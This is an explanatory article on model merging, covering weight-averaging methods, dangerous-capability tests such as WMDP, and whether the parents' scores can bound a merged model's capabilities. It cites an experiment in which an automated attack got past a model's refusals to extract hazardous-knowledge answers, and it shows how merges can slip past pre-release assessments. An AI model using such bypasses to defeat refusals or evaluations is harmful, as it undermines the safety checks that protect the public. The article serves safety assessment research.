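# Predicting a merged model's dangerous capabilities from assessments of its parent models

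## What is model merging, and what do tests for dangerous capabilities measure?

Model merging makes a new AI model by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones, without further training. Weights are the billions of learned numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. Anyone can merge open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, change and redistribute. Developers often test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, before they release it. But if someone later merges two tested models, perhaps nobody has tested the result, which is a problem for AI safety. The question is whether the original models' test results limit what the merged model can or will do.

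Most merges start from a family of related models. A developer trains a base model on a large body of text. Other people then train it further on narrower data, such as medical papers or conversations in Portuguese, to produce fine-tuned models. The models whose weights are merged are called parent models.

### How merging works

The simplest method is linear averaging. Let A and B stand for the complete lists of weights of two parents. The weights M of the merge are then

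M = (1 − λ)A + λB

where λ, the mixing weight, is the share that B contributes. At λ = 0 the merge is identical to A, at λ = 1 it is identical to B, and at λ = 0.5 it is the plain average. The formula applies to each position in the list separately, so the first weight of A mixes only with the first weight of B.

Another method works with what fine-tuning changed. Subtracting the base model's weights W from those of a fine-tuned model gives a task vector: a = A − W for one parent, b = B − W for the other. The merge adds these changes back to the base model, each with its own mixing weight:

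M = W + λ₁a + λ₂b

The two mixing weights do not have to sum to 1. If they do, W cancels out and the formula reduces to linear averaging. A negative mixing weight subtracts a change. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists removing toxic language as one use of this subtraction.

A toy model with three weights is small enough to merge by hand. Suppose the base model has weights (1.0, 2.0, −1.0), and two separate fine-tuning runs starting from it produce A = (1.4, 2.0, −1.2) and B = (1.0, 2.6, −0.6).

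| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model W | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Task vector a | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector b | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Linear average, λ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| Both task vectors added in full | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| TIES, nothing trimmed | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

Averaging keeps half of each parent's change. Adding the task vectors in full keeps the whole change wherever only one parent changed, as in the first two positions. In the third position, the parents changed in opposite directions, so the merged model gets an intermediate value that neither round of training produced.

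TIES, the method in the last row, targets such conflicts. It sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero, picks the sign with the larger total at each position, and averages only the entries with that sign. In the third position, +0.4 outweighs −0.2, so TIES keeps all of b's change and discards a's.

DARE sets a random fraction p of the entries in each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected total change the same. With p = 0.9, a tenth of the entries remain, each multiplied by ten. This can work because many of the changes from fine-tuning are redundant.

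SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, replaces the straight line between two parents with an arc. Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a vector shorter than their average length, and the arc avoids this shrinkage. If Ω is the angle between A and B, then M = [sin((1 − λ)Ω)·A + sin(λΩ)·B] / sin Ω.

Fine-tuning sometimes produces an adapter instead of a full new set of weights. An adapter is a small set of weight changes that are trained and stored separately while the base model stays frozen. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Multiplying the thin matrices together gives a task vector, so the formulas above also apply to adapters.

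Another technique stacks whole layers from different models on top of each other, without any averaging. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models Before and After* (2026) did this with the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5.

All the averaging methods normally need parents with the same architecture and a common ancestor. The architectures must match because the methods combine weights position by position. The common ancestor matters because networks trained separately can arrange the same units differently. For example, a network might have one internal unit that responds to feature x and another that responds to feature y. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. But averaging the original with the swapped copy gives two units that each respond half to x and half to y, so they no longer distinguish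 the features. A network with L internal layers of n units each has (n!)^L such equivalent arrangements, and two networks that start from different random weights will almost never settle on the same one. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's arrangement and usually moves the weights only a little. Models on the straight line between two models fine-tuned from the same base therefore tend to work about as well as those two do, a property called linear mode connectivity.

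Researchers have built methods that reorder the units of unrelated networks before averaging them. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Sapienza University of Rome, presents one that aligns several image classifiers at once. Merged language models still usually share an ancestor. Even these models can merge poorly, because very different fine-tuning can leave their weights too far apart or in conflict at too many positions.

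### Who merges models, and at what cost

According to Crisostomi, companies often merge models by fine-tuning a base model several times for the same task, with different settings, and averaging the results instead of keeping only the best run. Hobbyists in the open-source community more often combine models that others have tuned for different tasks, frequently without access to the training data. According to Crisostomi's thesis, merges make up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People submit models to a leaderboard to rank high on it, so merges may well be a smaller share of all models in use.

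There are many potential parents to choose from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) counted over 1.5 million models on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 added every month, and found that adapters were widely used among generative models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models and traced the family trees that link base models to their descendants. Further down these trees, documentation got shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Someone who picks parents from far down a family tree may therefore know little about them.

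The merge itself takes very little computing. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes MergeKit, a free program that loads only the weights each operation needs, so it can run on a laptop with limited memory and no graphics processor. Instead of code, the user writes a short text file that names the parents, the method and the mixing weights. The *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a family of Portuguese-language models used MergeKit and SLERP to combine Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models with their own fine-tuned versions.

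Very large models can be merged too. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) at the German consulting firm TNG merged two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the chat model V3-0324 and the reasoning model R1, each with 671 billion weights. Their program processed the 91,991 blocks of weights one at a time, with no training afterward. The version TNG released, R1T-Chimera, takes one group of blocks from R1 and the rest from V3-0324, which amounts to setting λ to 1 for some blocks and 0 for the others. By late May 2025, it was processing close to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day on a single hosting service.

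Running a model of that size does take powerful hardware (TNG used servers with eight data-center processors each), though a hosting service can provide it. Searching for a good recipe can also take a lot of computation if a program tries thousands of candidates and scores each one. Crisostomi reports a method that cuts this computation by up to 50 times, so that the search can run on a single graphics processor.

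### What an assessment before release measures

Assessments of dangerous models deal with capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and results about one of these do not carry over to the others.

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. To measure it, assessors try different prompts, give the model tools and sometimes train it further, because a weaker effort would understate what a determined user could achieve. A tendency is what the model does by default. A model that could explain how to attack a power grid but declines when asked has the capability and a tendency to refuse.

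Safeguards are measures that make it harder to misuse a model's capabilities. They include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking who gets access. A test of safeguards measures how much effort it takes to get past them. Refusal counts here as both a tendency of the model and a safeguard. Developers of open-weight models rely on it heavily because a filter on their own servers does not protect a downloaded copy. That copy has only whatever protection its weights contain, and merging changes the weights.

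In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran a small experiment that separates refusal from knowledge. They slightly reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question so that Yi-34B, an open-weight model from 2023, refused to answer. An automated attack, which searches for text that overcomes a refusal, then extracted the answers in fewer than 50 steps, so the refusals were poor evidence of what knowledge the model contained. The researchers also attacked a version of the model that had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the knowledge itself. This version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. Two questions are only an illustration, and the researchers conceded that their method does not stop people from teaching an open model the same material again.

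The benchmark from the same work, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has become a common public test of hazardous knowledge. The conference version by Li and colleagues has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, while an earlier version had 4,157. *ICCU* (2026), a study of unlearning, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from scenarios of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

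The test uses proxy questions because a public test that contained real instructions for weapons would itself be a hazard. These questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy in biology, but it comes from only two models and does not cover the other subjects.

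The standard procedure takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rates as most probable, without reading a written reply. A model that would decline to discuss the topic in conversation can therefore still get a high score, so the test measures knowledge but not refusal. Its classification is not settled, though. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, an entry in a public catalogue of ready-to-run tests, lists it under "Safeguards", perhaps because researchers also use the benchmark to check whether unlearning has worked.

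A multiple-choice test leaves out most of what an attacker would have to do, such as planning a project, finding out why an experiment failed and keeping at a task for days. Li and colleagues therefore concluded that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to reason from separate facts to a working sequence of steps.

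Developers use test results to judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold. This is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer has committed to act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model. Thresholds often describe consequences, such as a model giving an untrained person substantial help toward a biological weapon. No single test score can show whether a model would do this, and WMDP has no official pass mark. Assessors have to combine knowledge tests with practical tasks and, in some cases, trials that compare people with and without the model's help.

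Thresholds also make small differences in score matter. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 60% on some test, and two models pass with scores of 52% and 55%. A merge of the two would also pass at 57% but would fail at 63%, only eight points above its higher-scoring parent.

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights can run these tests on the parents, but not on a merge that users will make later. Users make merges on their own machines and can run or share them without telling anyone. Two parents may also have passed for different reasons. One might have extensive knowledge of pathogens but reason badly, while the other reasons well but has little knowledge of biology. A merge could combine one parent's knowledge with the other's reasoning, or it could dilute both, as the average in the toy example halved each parent's change. Merges do sometimes outscore both parents on ordinary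 benchmarks.

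## What would an upper bound from the parents look like, and does the mathematics supply one?

An upper bound is a number that the merge's score cannot exceed and that an assessor can calculate from tests of the parents. With such a number, a developer could clear every merge of two models by testing only those two models. A lower bound, such as a guarantee that the merge will answer at least half the questions correctly, would not help, because it cannot show that the merge lacks a dangerous capability. The assessor must also be able to calculate the upper bound without running the merge, since anyone who can run the merge can simply test it.

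### Four candidate bounds

Let s(A), s(B) and s(M) stand for the shares of test questions that the two parents and the merge answer correctly.

The simplest candidate is that the merge scores no higher than its best parent: s(M) ≤ max(s(A), s(B)). If this bound held, merging would need no attention, because merging any group of models that were each below a danger threshold could only produce a model that was also below it.

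A stricter candidate bound is the weighted average of the parents' scores, (1 − λ)s(A) + λs(B). If it held, an assessor could conclude that mixing a dangerous model with a harmless one dilutes the danger at least in proportion to the mixing weight. An average never exceeds the larger of two numbers, so a merge that obeyed this bound would also score no higher than its higher-scoring parent.

Another possible bound is that the merge correctly answers only questions that at least one parent answers correctly. To use this union bound, an assessor needs the parents' results for each question, because total scores do not show how far the two sets of correct answers overlap. The union bound allows higher scores than the best-parent bound, but if it held, the merge could not answer any question that both parents got wrong. Under the best-parent bound, a merge could score below its best parent overall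 and still answer an important question that neither parent could.

The last candidate for an upper bound is the highest score any parent reaches after strong fine-tuning on relevant material. The assumption is that training is a more powerful way of changing weights than merging, so if every parent stays below the threshold even after training, their merges should too. Whether this holds is more a question for experiments than for algebra.

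The choice of bound affects the verdict. Take the developer with a 60% limit whose two models scored 52% and 55%. Suppose that both models answer the same 45% of the questions, and that fine-tuning raises their scores to 68% and 71%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Candidate bound | Highest score the merge could get | Below the 60% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Best parent | 55% | Yes |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.5 | 53.5% | Yes |
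| Questions that at least one parent answers | 52 + 55 − 45 = 62% | No |
| Best parent after fine-tuning | 71% | No |

The same bounds make sense for tendencies if the score is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The fine-tuning bound is then of little use, because fine-tuning can remove refusals and raise the bound close to 100%.

Researchers sometimes assume such a bound. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which were further trained to follow instructions and behave safely. They argued that the base model sets a "safety floor" and that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". This is plausible for tendencies, since a base model has had little training to refuse. But they gave no proof, and some of their merges did slightly worse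 than the base model on a toxicity test and scored slightly higher than both parents on WMDP.

### Linear mode connectivity limits losses of ability

Most of the mathematics of merging deals with loss, a measure of how wrong a model is. For a multiple-choice question, the usual measure is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is 0 when p = 1 and 1.39 when p = 0.25, as for a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options. The loss on a whole test is the average over its questions.

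Low loss goes with high ability, so an upper bound on a merged model's loss is a lower bound on its ability. This is easy to overlook when a paper gives an "upper bound" for merged models.

The first such limit comes from linear mode connectivity, the property that lets related models merge well. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured it by testing merges of two trained networks at 30 evenly spaced mixing weights. They took the highest error rate (the share of wrong answers) across these weights and subtracted the two networks' average error rate to get the height of the error barrier. They counted the networks as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points.

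Their networks were image classifiers. In the basic experiment, two copies of a network started from the same random weights and trained on the same images in different random orders. For all but the smallest network, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. The researchers then trained a single network before copying it, and the barrier disappeared if this shared training was long enough. The small ResNet-20 needed 3% of its training before the split, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. Models fine-tuned from one base model share a much longer stretch of training than that, which fits with their tendency to merge well, although these experiments did not include language models.

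Linear mode connectivity limits how much ability a merge can lose, but not how much it can gain. Suppose two parents each get 40% of the questions wrong, and every merge between them gets fewer wrong. The highest error on the line between them is the parents' 40%, so the barrier is zero, even if the merge in the middle makes no mistakes.

### Convexity points the wrong way

Convexity gives a more exact limit. The loss is convex between the parents if its graph against λ has the shape of a bowl, so that it never rises above the straight line joining its two ends. In that case

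loss(M) ≤ (1 − λ)·loss(A) + λ·loss(B)

If the loss is convex and the parents have losses of 1.0 and 1.2, the halfway merge has a loss of at most 1.1, but it could be 1.05 or 0.2. This bound guarantees a minimum level of capability, which is what someone building a merge wants. A safety assessor needs a maximum level, which would require a lower bound on the loss.

The opposite shape, concavity, would provide that guarantee. If the graph bulged upward between the parents, the merge's loss would be at least the weighted average of the parents' losses. But the merge would then do worse, by this measure, than its parents do on average. People have little reason to share or use such a merge, so the bound would hold mainly for the merges that matter least.

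In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied averages of models that they had fine-tuned from the same base with different settings. They pointed out that convex loss does not guarantee that a merge will outperform both parents, because the lowest loss on the line between the parents can be at one of them. A merge can still outperform both parents when the loss is convex.

Even the minimum is not certain, since real networks are not always convex between parents. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between image classifiers fine-tuned with high learning rates, meaning large steps in training. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 32 times to judge whether sentences are grammatical. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, the best version scored 63.1, and the model made by averaging the weights of all 32 scored 1.9. Some of the 32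 may have been poor before merging, because their training settings varied widely.

### The smoothness bound works both ways, but nobody can use it

There is a limit in both directions if the slope of the loss cannot change too quickly along the line between the parents:

|loss(M) − [(1 − λ)·loss(A) + λ·loss(B)]| ≤ (β/2) · λ(1 − λ) · ‖A − B‖²

The left side is how far the merge's loss is above or below the weighted average of the parents' losses. On the right, ‖A − B‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the parents' corresponding weights. The factor λ(1 − λ) is zero at either parent and peaks at 1/4 halfway between them. The smoothness constant β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of distance anywhere on the line.

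The bound comes from an exact identity. Let ℓ(t) be the loss at mixing weight t, and let ℓ″(t) be its second derivative, which measures how sharply the graph curves. Then

(1 − λ)·loss(A) + λ·loss(B) − loss(M) = ∫₀¹ w(t)·ℓ″(t) dt

where w(t) is the smaller of (1 − λ)t and λ(1 − t). Wortsman and colleagues derived this identity for a model's outputs, and the same steps work for its loss. The integral of w(t) from 0 to 1 is λ(1 − λ)/2. The size of ℓ″(t) is at most β‖A − B‖². Multiplying the two gives the bound.

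The identity also implies that the merge's loss falls well below the average of its parents' losses when ℓ″(t) is large and positive. Geometrically, the parents sit on opposite walls of a valley in the loss landscape, and the merge lands near the bottom.

In the three-weight example, the parents differ by 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6, so ‖A − B‖² = 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.88. At λ = 0.5, the merge's loss can differ from the parents' average loss by at most 0.11β. That limit is tight if β is 1, but if β is 100 it rises to 11, which is too loose to be useful for a loss that starts near 1 and cannot fall below 0.

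This problem is much worse for large models. If two parents have 8 billion weights each, and every weight differs by only 0.001, the squared distance between them is 8,000 and the permitted departure at λ = 0.5 is 1,000β. To predict the merge's loss to within 0.1, an assessor would need to know that β is no larger than 0.0001.

Nobody knows a useful β for a large model. β has to cover the sharpest bend anywhere on the line, and a network with billions of weights and many layers can bend sharply where no one has looked. Measuring the curvature at a few points gives only a lower limit on β. Each of those points is a merge, so measuring there means running merged models, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary. A value derived from the architecture alone would have to allow for the worst case in every layer, and these allowances multiply.

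Even with a good value for β, a bound on the merged model's loss may not limit its score. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) measures barriers separately in cross-entropy and in classification error, and the two can behave very differently. On a test with four options per question, like WMDP, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 1.39 and scores at chance. A model that always gives the right option a probability of 0.26, and each wrong option slightly less than 0.25, has a loss of 1.35 but gets every question right. A guarantee that the merged model's loss will stay above 1.3 would therefore not limit its score.

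### Two wrong parents can average to a right answer

The smoothness bound would become exact if a model's outputs were linear in its weights, so that doubling a change to the weights doubled the change in the outputs. The merge's outputs would then be the weighted average of its parents' outputs. Even then, the merge could correctly answer a question that both parents get wrong.

In this invented example, a question has three possible answers, and the second is correct. Each row shows the probability a model assigns to each answer.

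| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 (right) | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Parent B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average of the log-probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.264 | 0.472 | 0.264 |

Parent A picks the first answer and parent B picks the third, and both are wrong. Their average picks the second answer, which is right, whichever way one takes the average. Each parent assigns a low probability to the other's wrong answer, so the answer that both rank second has the highest probability in the average.

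On a test made up entirely of such questions, both parents would score 0% and the merge 100%, which breaks the best-parent, weighted-average and union bounds. Averaging the probabilities also leaves the loss at 0.92, the same as each parent's, so even a perfect limit on loss would not have revealed the jump in score. The example does not break the fine-tuning bound, because fine-tuning could probably teach either parent to give the answer it already ranks second.

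This pattern is plausible. A logit ensemble runs several models on the same question and averages their outputs before choosing an answer. Wortsman and colleagues note that research has found ensembles often make fewer errors than any of their members.

The weighted-average bound would hold for a system that picked one of the parents at random instead of merging them. *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2025) proves that the expected error of such a system is exactly the weighted average of the models' errors. But a merge uses the weights of both parents for every answer, so their mistakes can cancel out.

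Exact linearity would still let an assessor calculate the merged model's answers without making the merge, by averaging the parents' probabilities for every question. The assessor would need the full probabilities, not just the parents' scores. But real networks are not linear enough for this to work.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image-recognition tasks and added the resulting task vectors to the base model. The merged models' average accuracy was between 71.4% and 85.1%, depending on the CLIP model used. When they replaced each network with its linear approximation around the base model and added the same task vectors, average accuracy fell to between 57.1% and 75.2%. The merged models had relied on nonlinear behavior that the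 approximation leaves out.

Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the difference in loss between a merge and the ensemble of its parents, and checked it on 21 pairs of CLIP models. The formula closely tracked the true difference once they left out models trained with the highest learning rate. But one term is the curvature of the loss at the merge, so an assessor would have to run the merge to use it. The formula is also only an approximation, so it can help predict a merge's scores but can't guarantee an upper bound on them.

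### Weight disentanglement would give a bound in an ideal case

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed another explanation for why adding task vectors works, which they call weight disentanglement. In its ideal form, it implies an upper bound. Suppose one parent learned about medicine, the other learned Portuguese, and no input belongs to both tasks. The network is disentangled if each task vector changes its behavior only on inputs from its own task. The merge W + λ₁a + λ₂b then gives the same outputs as W + λ₁a on every medical input, as W + λ₂b on every Portuguese input, and as the base model on all other inputs.

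With both mixing weights at 1, the merge would answer medical questions exactly as the medical parent does and Portuguese questions exactly as the Portuguese parent does. On everything else, the merge and both parents would behave like the base model. The merge could never answer a question that neither parent answers, so the union bound would hold. This property is stronger than anything linearity provides, and it does not require the network to be linear.

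But the conditions are hard to meet. A medical question in Portuguese belongs to both tasks, and the definition excludes such overlaps. Overlaps worry assessors most, as when a question requires both knowledge of pathogens and skill in reasoning. Also, if each mixing weight is 0.5, disentanglement ties the merge to half-strength versions of the parents, which may be untested. An assessor could test these versions, but would have to cover every strength a user might choose.

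Real models also satisfy the property only roughly. If the CLIP models had been fully disentangled, adding the eight task vectors in full would have preserved each fine-tuned model's accuracy on its own task. But with the best mixing weight the researchers found, the merges kept between 76.5% and 88.8% of that accuracy.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the shortfall with a disentanglement error. For each of two tasks, they counted how often the merge's prediction differed from that of the base model with only that task's vector added, then summed the two rates. The error was small when both mixing weights were small and grew when they exceeded 1. Two models that give different answers to 12% of the questions cannot differ in score by more than 12 percentage points. A disagreement rate therefore limits how far the merge can score above or below the other model, but measuring that rate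 requires running the merge.

Even perfect disentanglement would apply to each input separately, but a model receives many inputs in turn during a long task. Suppose a task has two steps, and one parent can do only the first and the other only the second. Each parent would score zero on the task, but a merged model that keeps both abilities would finish it. The union bound would then fail for the whole task even though it holds for each step.

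### Recent theorems guarantee ability

Since late 2025, researchers have proved more general theorems about how well merged models perform on unseen data. These theorems are more elaborate than the convexity argument but bound error in the same direction.

One theorem by Dalili and Mahdavi gives an upper bound on a merge's loss across several tasks. The bound is lower when the parents do well on their own tasks, the tasks resemble each other, the parents' weights lie close together, and the loss is flat around the models, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. The theorem assumes that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the base model, an assumption that the experiments with CLIP had already called into question. Several terms in the formula also depend on measurements of the merge itself.

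Their second theorem does not need that assumption. It says that a merge's excess error, averaged over the tasks, is at most

√(2·D(parents, merge)) + √(2·D(truth, parents))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term is small if the merge imitates each parent on that parent's own task, and the second is small if the parents are accurate. Dalili and Mahdavi used the first term as a target for choosing mixing weights. On eight image-recognition tasks with a small CLIP model, their method reached an average accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 66.3% for simple averaging and 90.3% for the separate fine-tuned models.

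That is a good result for someone who wants a merge to keep its parents' abilities, because the merge is nearly as good as it could be when both terms are small. An assessor learns much less from it. If the parents do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, the second term is large, and the merge could do badly or well without violating the theorem. The inequality is therefore least informative about weak parents, which are the ones an assessor would hope to clear.

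*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on a merged model's excess error from factors including the number of training steps, the learning rate, the amount of data and the differences between tasks. Longer fine-tuning lowers one part of the bound and raises another, so it can make a parent better at its own task but less suitable for merging. Li, Tang and colleagues compared the bound with results from thousands of fine-tuned image classifiers on up to 20 tasks, and report that accuracy mostly rose and fell as predicted. This supports using the bound to predict trends, but does not confirm its value for any particular merge.

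The theorem also assumes that a smoothness constant exists without giving its size. It covers only non-negative mixing weights that sum to 1, which excludes merges that add several task vectors in full. Li and colleagues point out that people who publish models on sites such as Hugging Face often do not disclose their training settings. An assessor would therefore lack many of the numbers that the formula needs, even if it gave an upper bound on ability.

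Crisostomi's thesis likewise includes an upper bound on the loss across several tasks. The field naturally works in this direction, because people who build merges want to know that the result will be good enough. A safety guarantee would require a theorem that gives a minimum for the merge's error, based on tests of the parents. Some minimums exist regardless of the parents. For example, no model can reliably predict a fair coin toss. But a test of hazardous knowledge consists of questions with known answers, so the lowest possible error is zero.

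Such a theorem would probably have to start from an explanation of why merged models sometimes do better than both parents. Hu and colleagues observed this repeatedly and offered a geometric interpretation based on linear mode connectivity, but acknowledged that they had no formal theory. Until someone develops one, only experiments can show how large the gains get.

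## Do merged models do things that neither parent could do?

Merged models sometimes outscore both parents, but many score between them or below both. A few have solved problems that neither parent solved. In the published cases, though, the merge seems to combine abilities that its parents already had, and nobody has clearly shown a merge with an ability that both parents lacked.

Researchers often call the successes "emergent", which can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the merged model answers more questions correctly than its best parent, perhaps only because the parents' mistakes cancel out. A stronger claim is that it can do a task that needs one skill from each parent. The strongest is that it has a new ability, one that neither parent shows even when someone tries hard to bring it out.

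A merged model that scores higher than both parents breaks the best-parent bound, and one that combines their skills can also break the union bound. A new ability could break even the fine-tuning bound, because neither parent would have a latent ability that a little training could bring out.

### A Japanese mathematics model

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), from Sakana AI, describes the best-known example, a merged model built to solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Its three parents were all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma is a general Japanese model, while WizardMath and Abel specialize in mathematics in English.

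The test had 250 school-level word problems in Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

The merging method, TIES combined with DARE, had two settings for each parent: its mixing weight and the share of its changes to keep. An evolutionary algorithm chose these settings by trying a batch of combinations, scoring the resulting merges and concentrating the next batch around the best ones. The search ran for 1,000 trials and scored each merge on 1,069 problems separate from the 250 test problems.

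| Model | Score when the reasoning must be in Japanese | Score under a second procedure, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6% | 29.6% |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4% | 38.8% |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Merge of all three | 52.0% | 50.0% |

On the main test, the merge beat its best parent by 22 points. Stacking layers from this merge and Shisa Gamma gave a larger model that scored 55.2%.

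Akiba and colleagues compared the answers problem by problem and found that the merge solved some that all three parents had missed. This could not be inferred from these totals alone, because the parents' scores add up to 58%, so in principle the merge could have got its 52% from problems that at least one parent solved.

The overall scores are enough to show that their second merge breaks the union bound. Its parents, each with 13 billion weights, were a Japanese model that scored 13.2% (33 problems) and a mathematics model that scored 8.0% (20 problems). Together, the parents solved at most 53 problems. The merge scored 31.2% (78 problems), so it solved at least 25 that neither parent did.

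### New mathematics, or English mathematics in Japanese?

One parent, WizardMath, already had most of the mathematical ability. It scores 83.2% on the English test from which the 250 problems came, a higher share than the merge solved in Japanese. The language rule also lowered the parents' scores, because it counted correct solutions written in English as wrong.

About half of the merge's 22-point lead depended on how the researchers gave the test. The last column of the table shows scores from a standard set of Japanese benchmarks, which includes the same mathematics test but with different prompts and with examples given first. On that version, the best parent scores 38.8% and the merge leads by 11 points.

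Akiba and colleagues also looked at problems that a merged model solved but its mathematics parent missed, using a 13-billion-weight pair that they had combined by stacking layers. They found two main patterns: the parent reasoned correctly but in English, or it reasoned in Japanese but misunderstood the problem or made a mistake while solving it.

The merged model also lost some mathematical ability. One problem asks for the total inner volume of three boxes that measure 5 by 6 by 4 inches and have walls one inch thick. The answer is 3 × (3 × 4 × 2) = 72 cubic inches, which WizardMath gave when the question was in English. When the question was in Japanese, WizardMath answered 288 and the merged model answered 351.

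A question about Setsubun, a Japanese festival held the day before the traditional first day of spring, is better evidence of combined skills. The task is to add the months and days of the last two festivals, given that the first day of spring fell on February 3 last year and February 4 this year. The festivals were on February 2 and February 3, so the answer is 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9.

Only the merged model answered this question correctly. Shisa Gamma placed last year's festival correctly but put this year's on February 1, then added the two dates to produce a third date. Even when given the question in English, WizardMath did not apply the fact about the festival, so it used the first days of spring themselves and answered 11. The researchers picked out this one example, so it is weak evidence of how often such combinations happen.

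A merged model can also outscore its parents by recovering an ability that an earlier ancestor had. On JAQKET, a test of Japanese quiz questions, the three parents scored between 68.0% and 69.0%, and the merge scored 77.7%. One of the parents, Shisa Gamma, descends from an earlier Japanese model that scores 89.5%. Shisa Gamma may have kept much of that model's knowledge while becoming worse at expressing it. If so, its score understated what it could contribute to a merge.

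The experiment is also a rare test of the fine-tuning bound. Akiba and colleagues fine-tuned each parent on the 1,069 problems they had used for the search. The best result was WizardMath's 43.2%, almost nine points below the merge, so the bound failed, at least for this amount of training. Three passes over those problems is a modest amount, and more data might have taken a parent past 52%. Even this training more than doubled WizardMath's score, which again suggests that WizardMath already had much of the ability.

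### Mathematics with code, and mathematics with finance

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) tested combined skills more directly. They trained two adapters for Llama-7B, one on mathematics problems and one on programming instructions. The test, GSM-Hard, has 1,319 word problems with awkwardly large numbers, such as pies cut into 425,558 pieces. The model has to write a short Python program that computes the answer, so the task requires both skills.

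The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the programming adapter 8.0% and the mathematics adapter 14.2%. The merged model solved 21.1%, more than the 18.8% solved by a single adapter trained on both sets of data.

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merge must have solved problems that neither adapter could. The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the programming adapter gained 2.1 points over it, and the mathematics adapter gained 8.3, so together the adapters should cover at most 5.9 + 2.1 + 8.3 = 16.3%. The merge exceeded that by almost 5 points, which leaves about 63 problems that only the merge solved.

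This argument assumes that both adapters still solve everything the base model solves, which the researchers call reasonable. But fine-tuned models often lose some of what they could do before. Without the assumption, the argument fails, because the two adapters' scores add up to 22.2%, more than the merge's score, so between them they could have solved every problem the merge solved. The Japanese pair with 13 billion weights is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

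Prabhakar and colleagues also trained the mixing weights, two for each layer, on a small sample of both adapters' data, so this was not merging in the strict sense. Setting every weight to 0.5 instead gave worse results.

Merging worked less well for other combinations. In one experiment, the researchers trained adapters on the same letter-counting task with different prompt formats, then tested merges on formats that neither adapter was trained on. Some pairs worked well, but for one pair every merging method failed. When the researchers combined three formats, every merging method did worse than training one adapter on all the data.

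Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in later work on finance, *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*. They started with three descendants of Llama-3-8B that other groups had trained on large amounts of finance, mathematics or Japanese text. They merged each one with the base model, then merged the two most successful results, and finally added the third.

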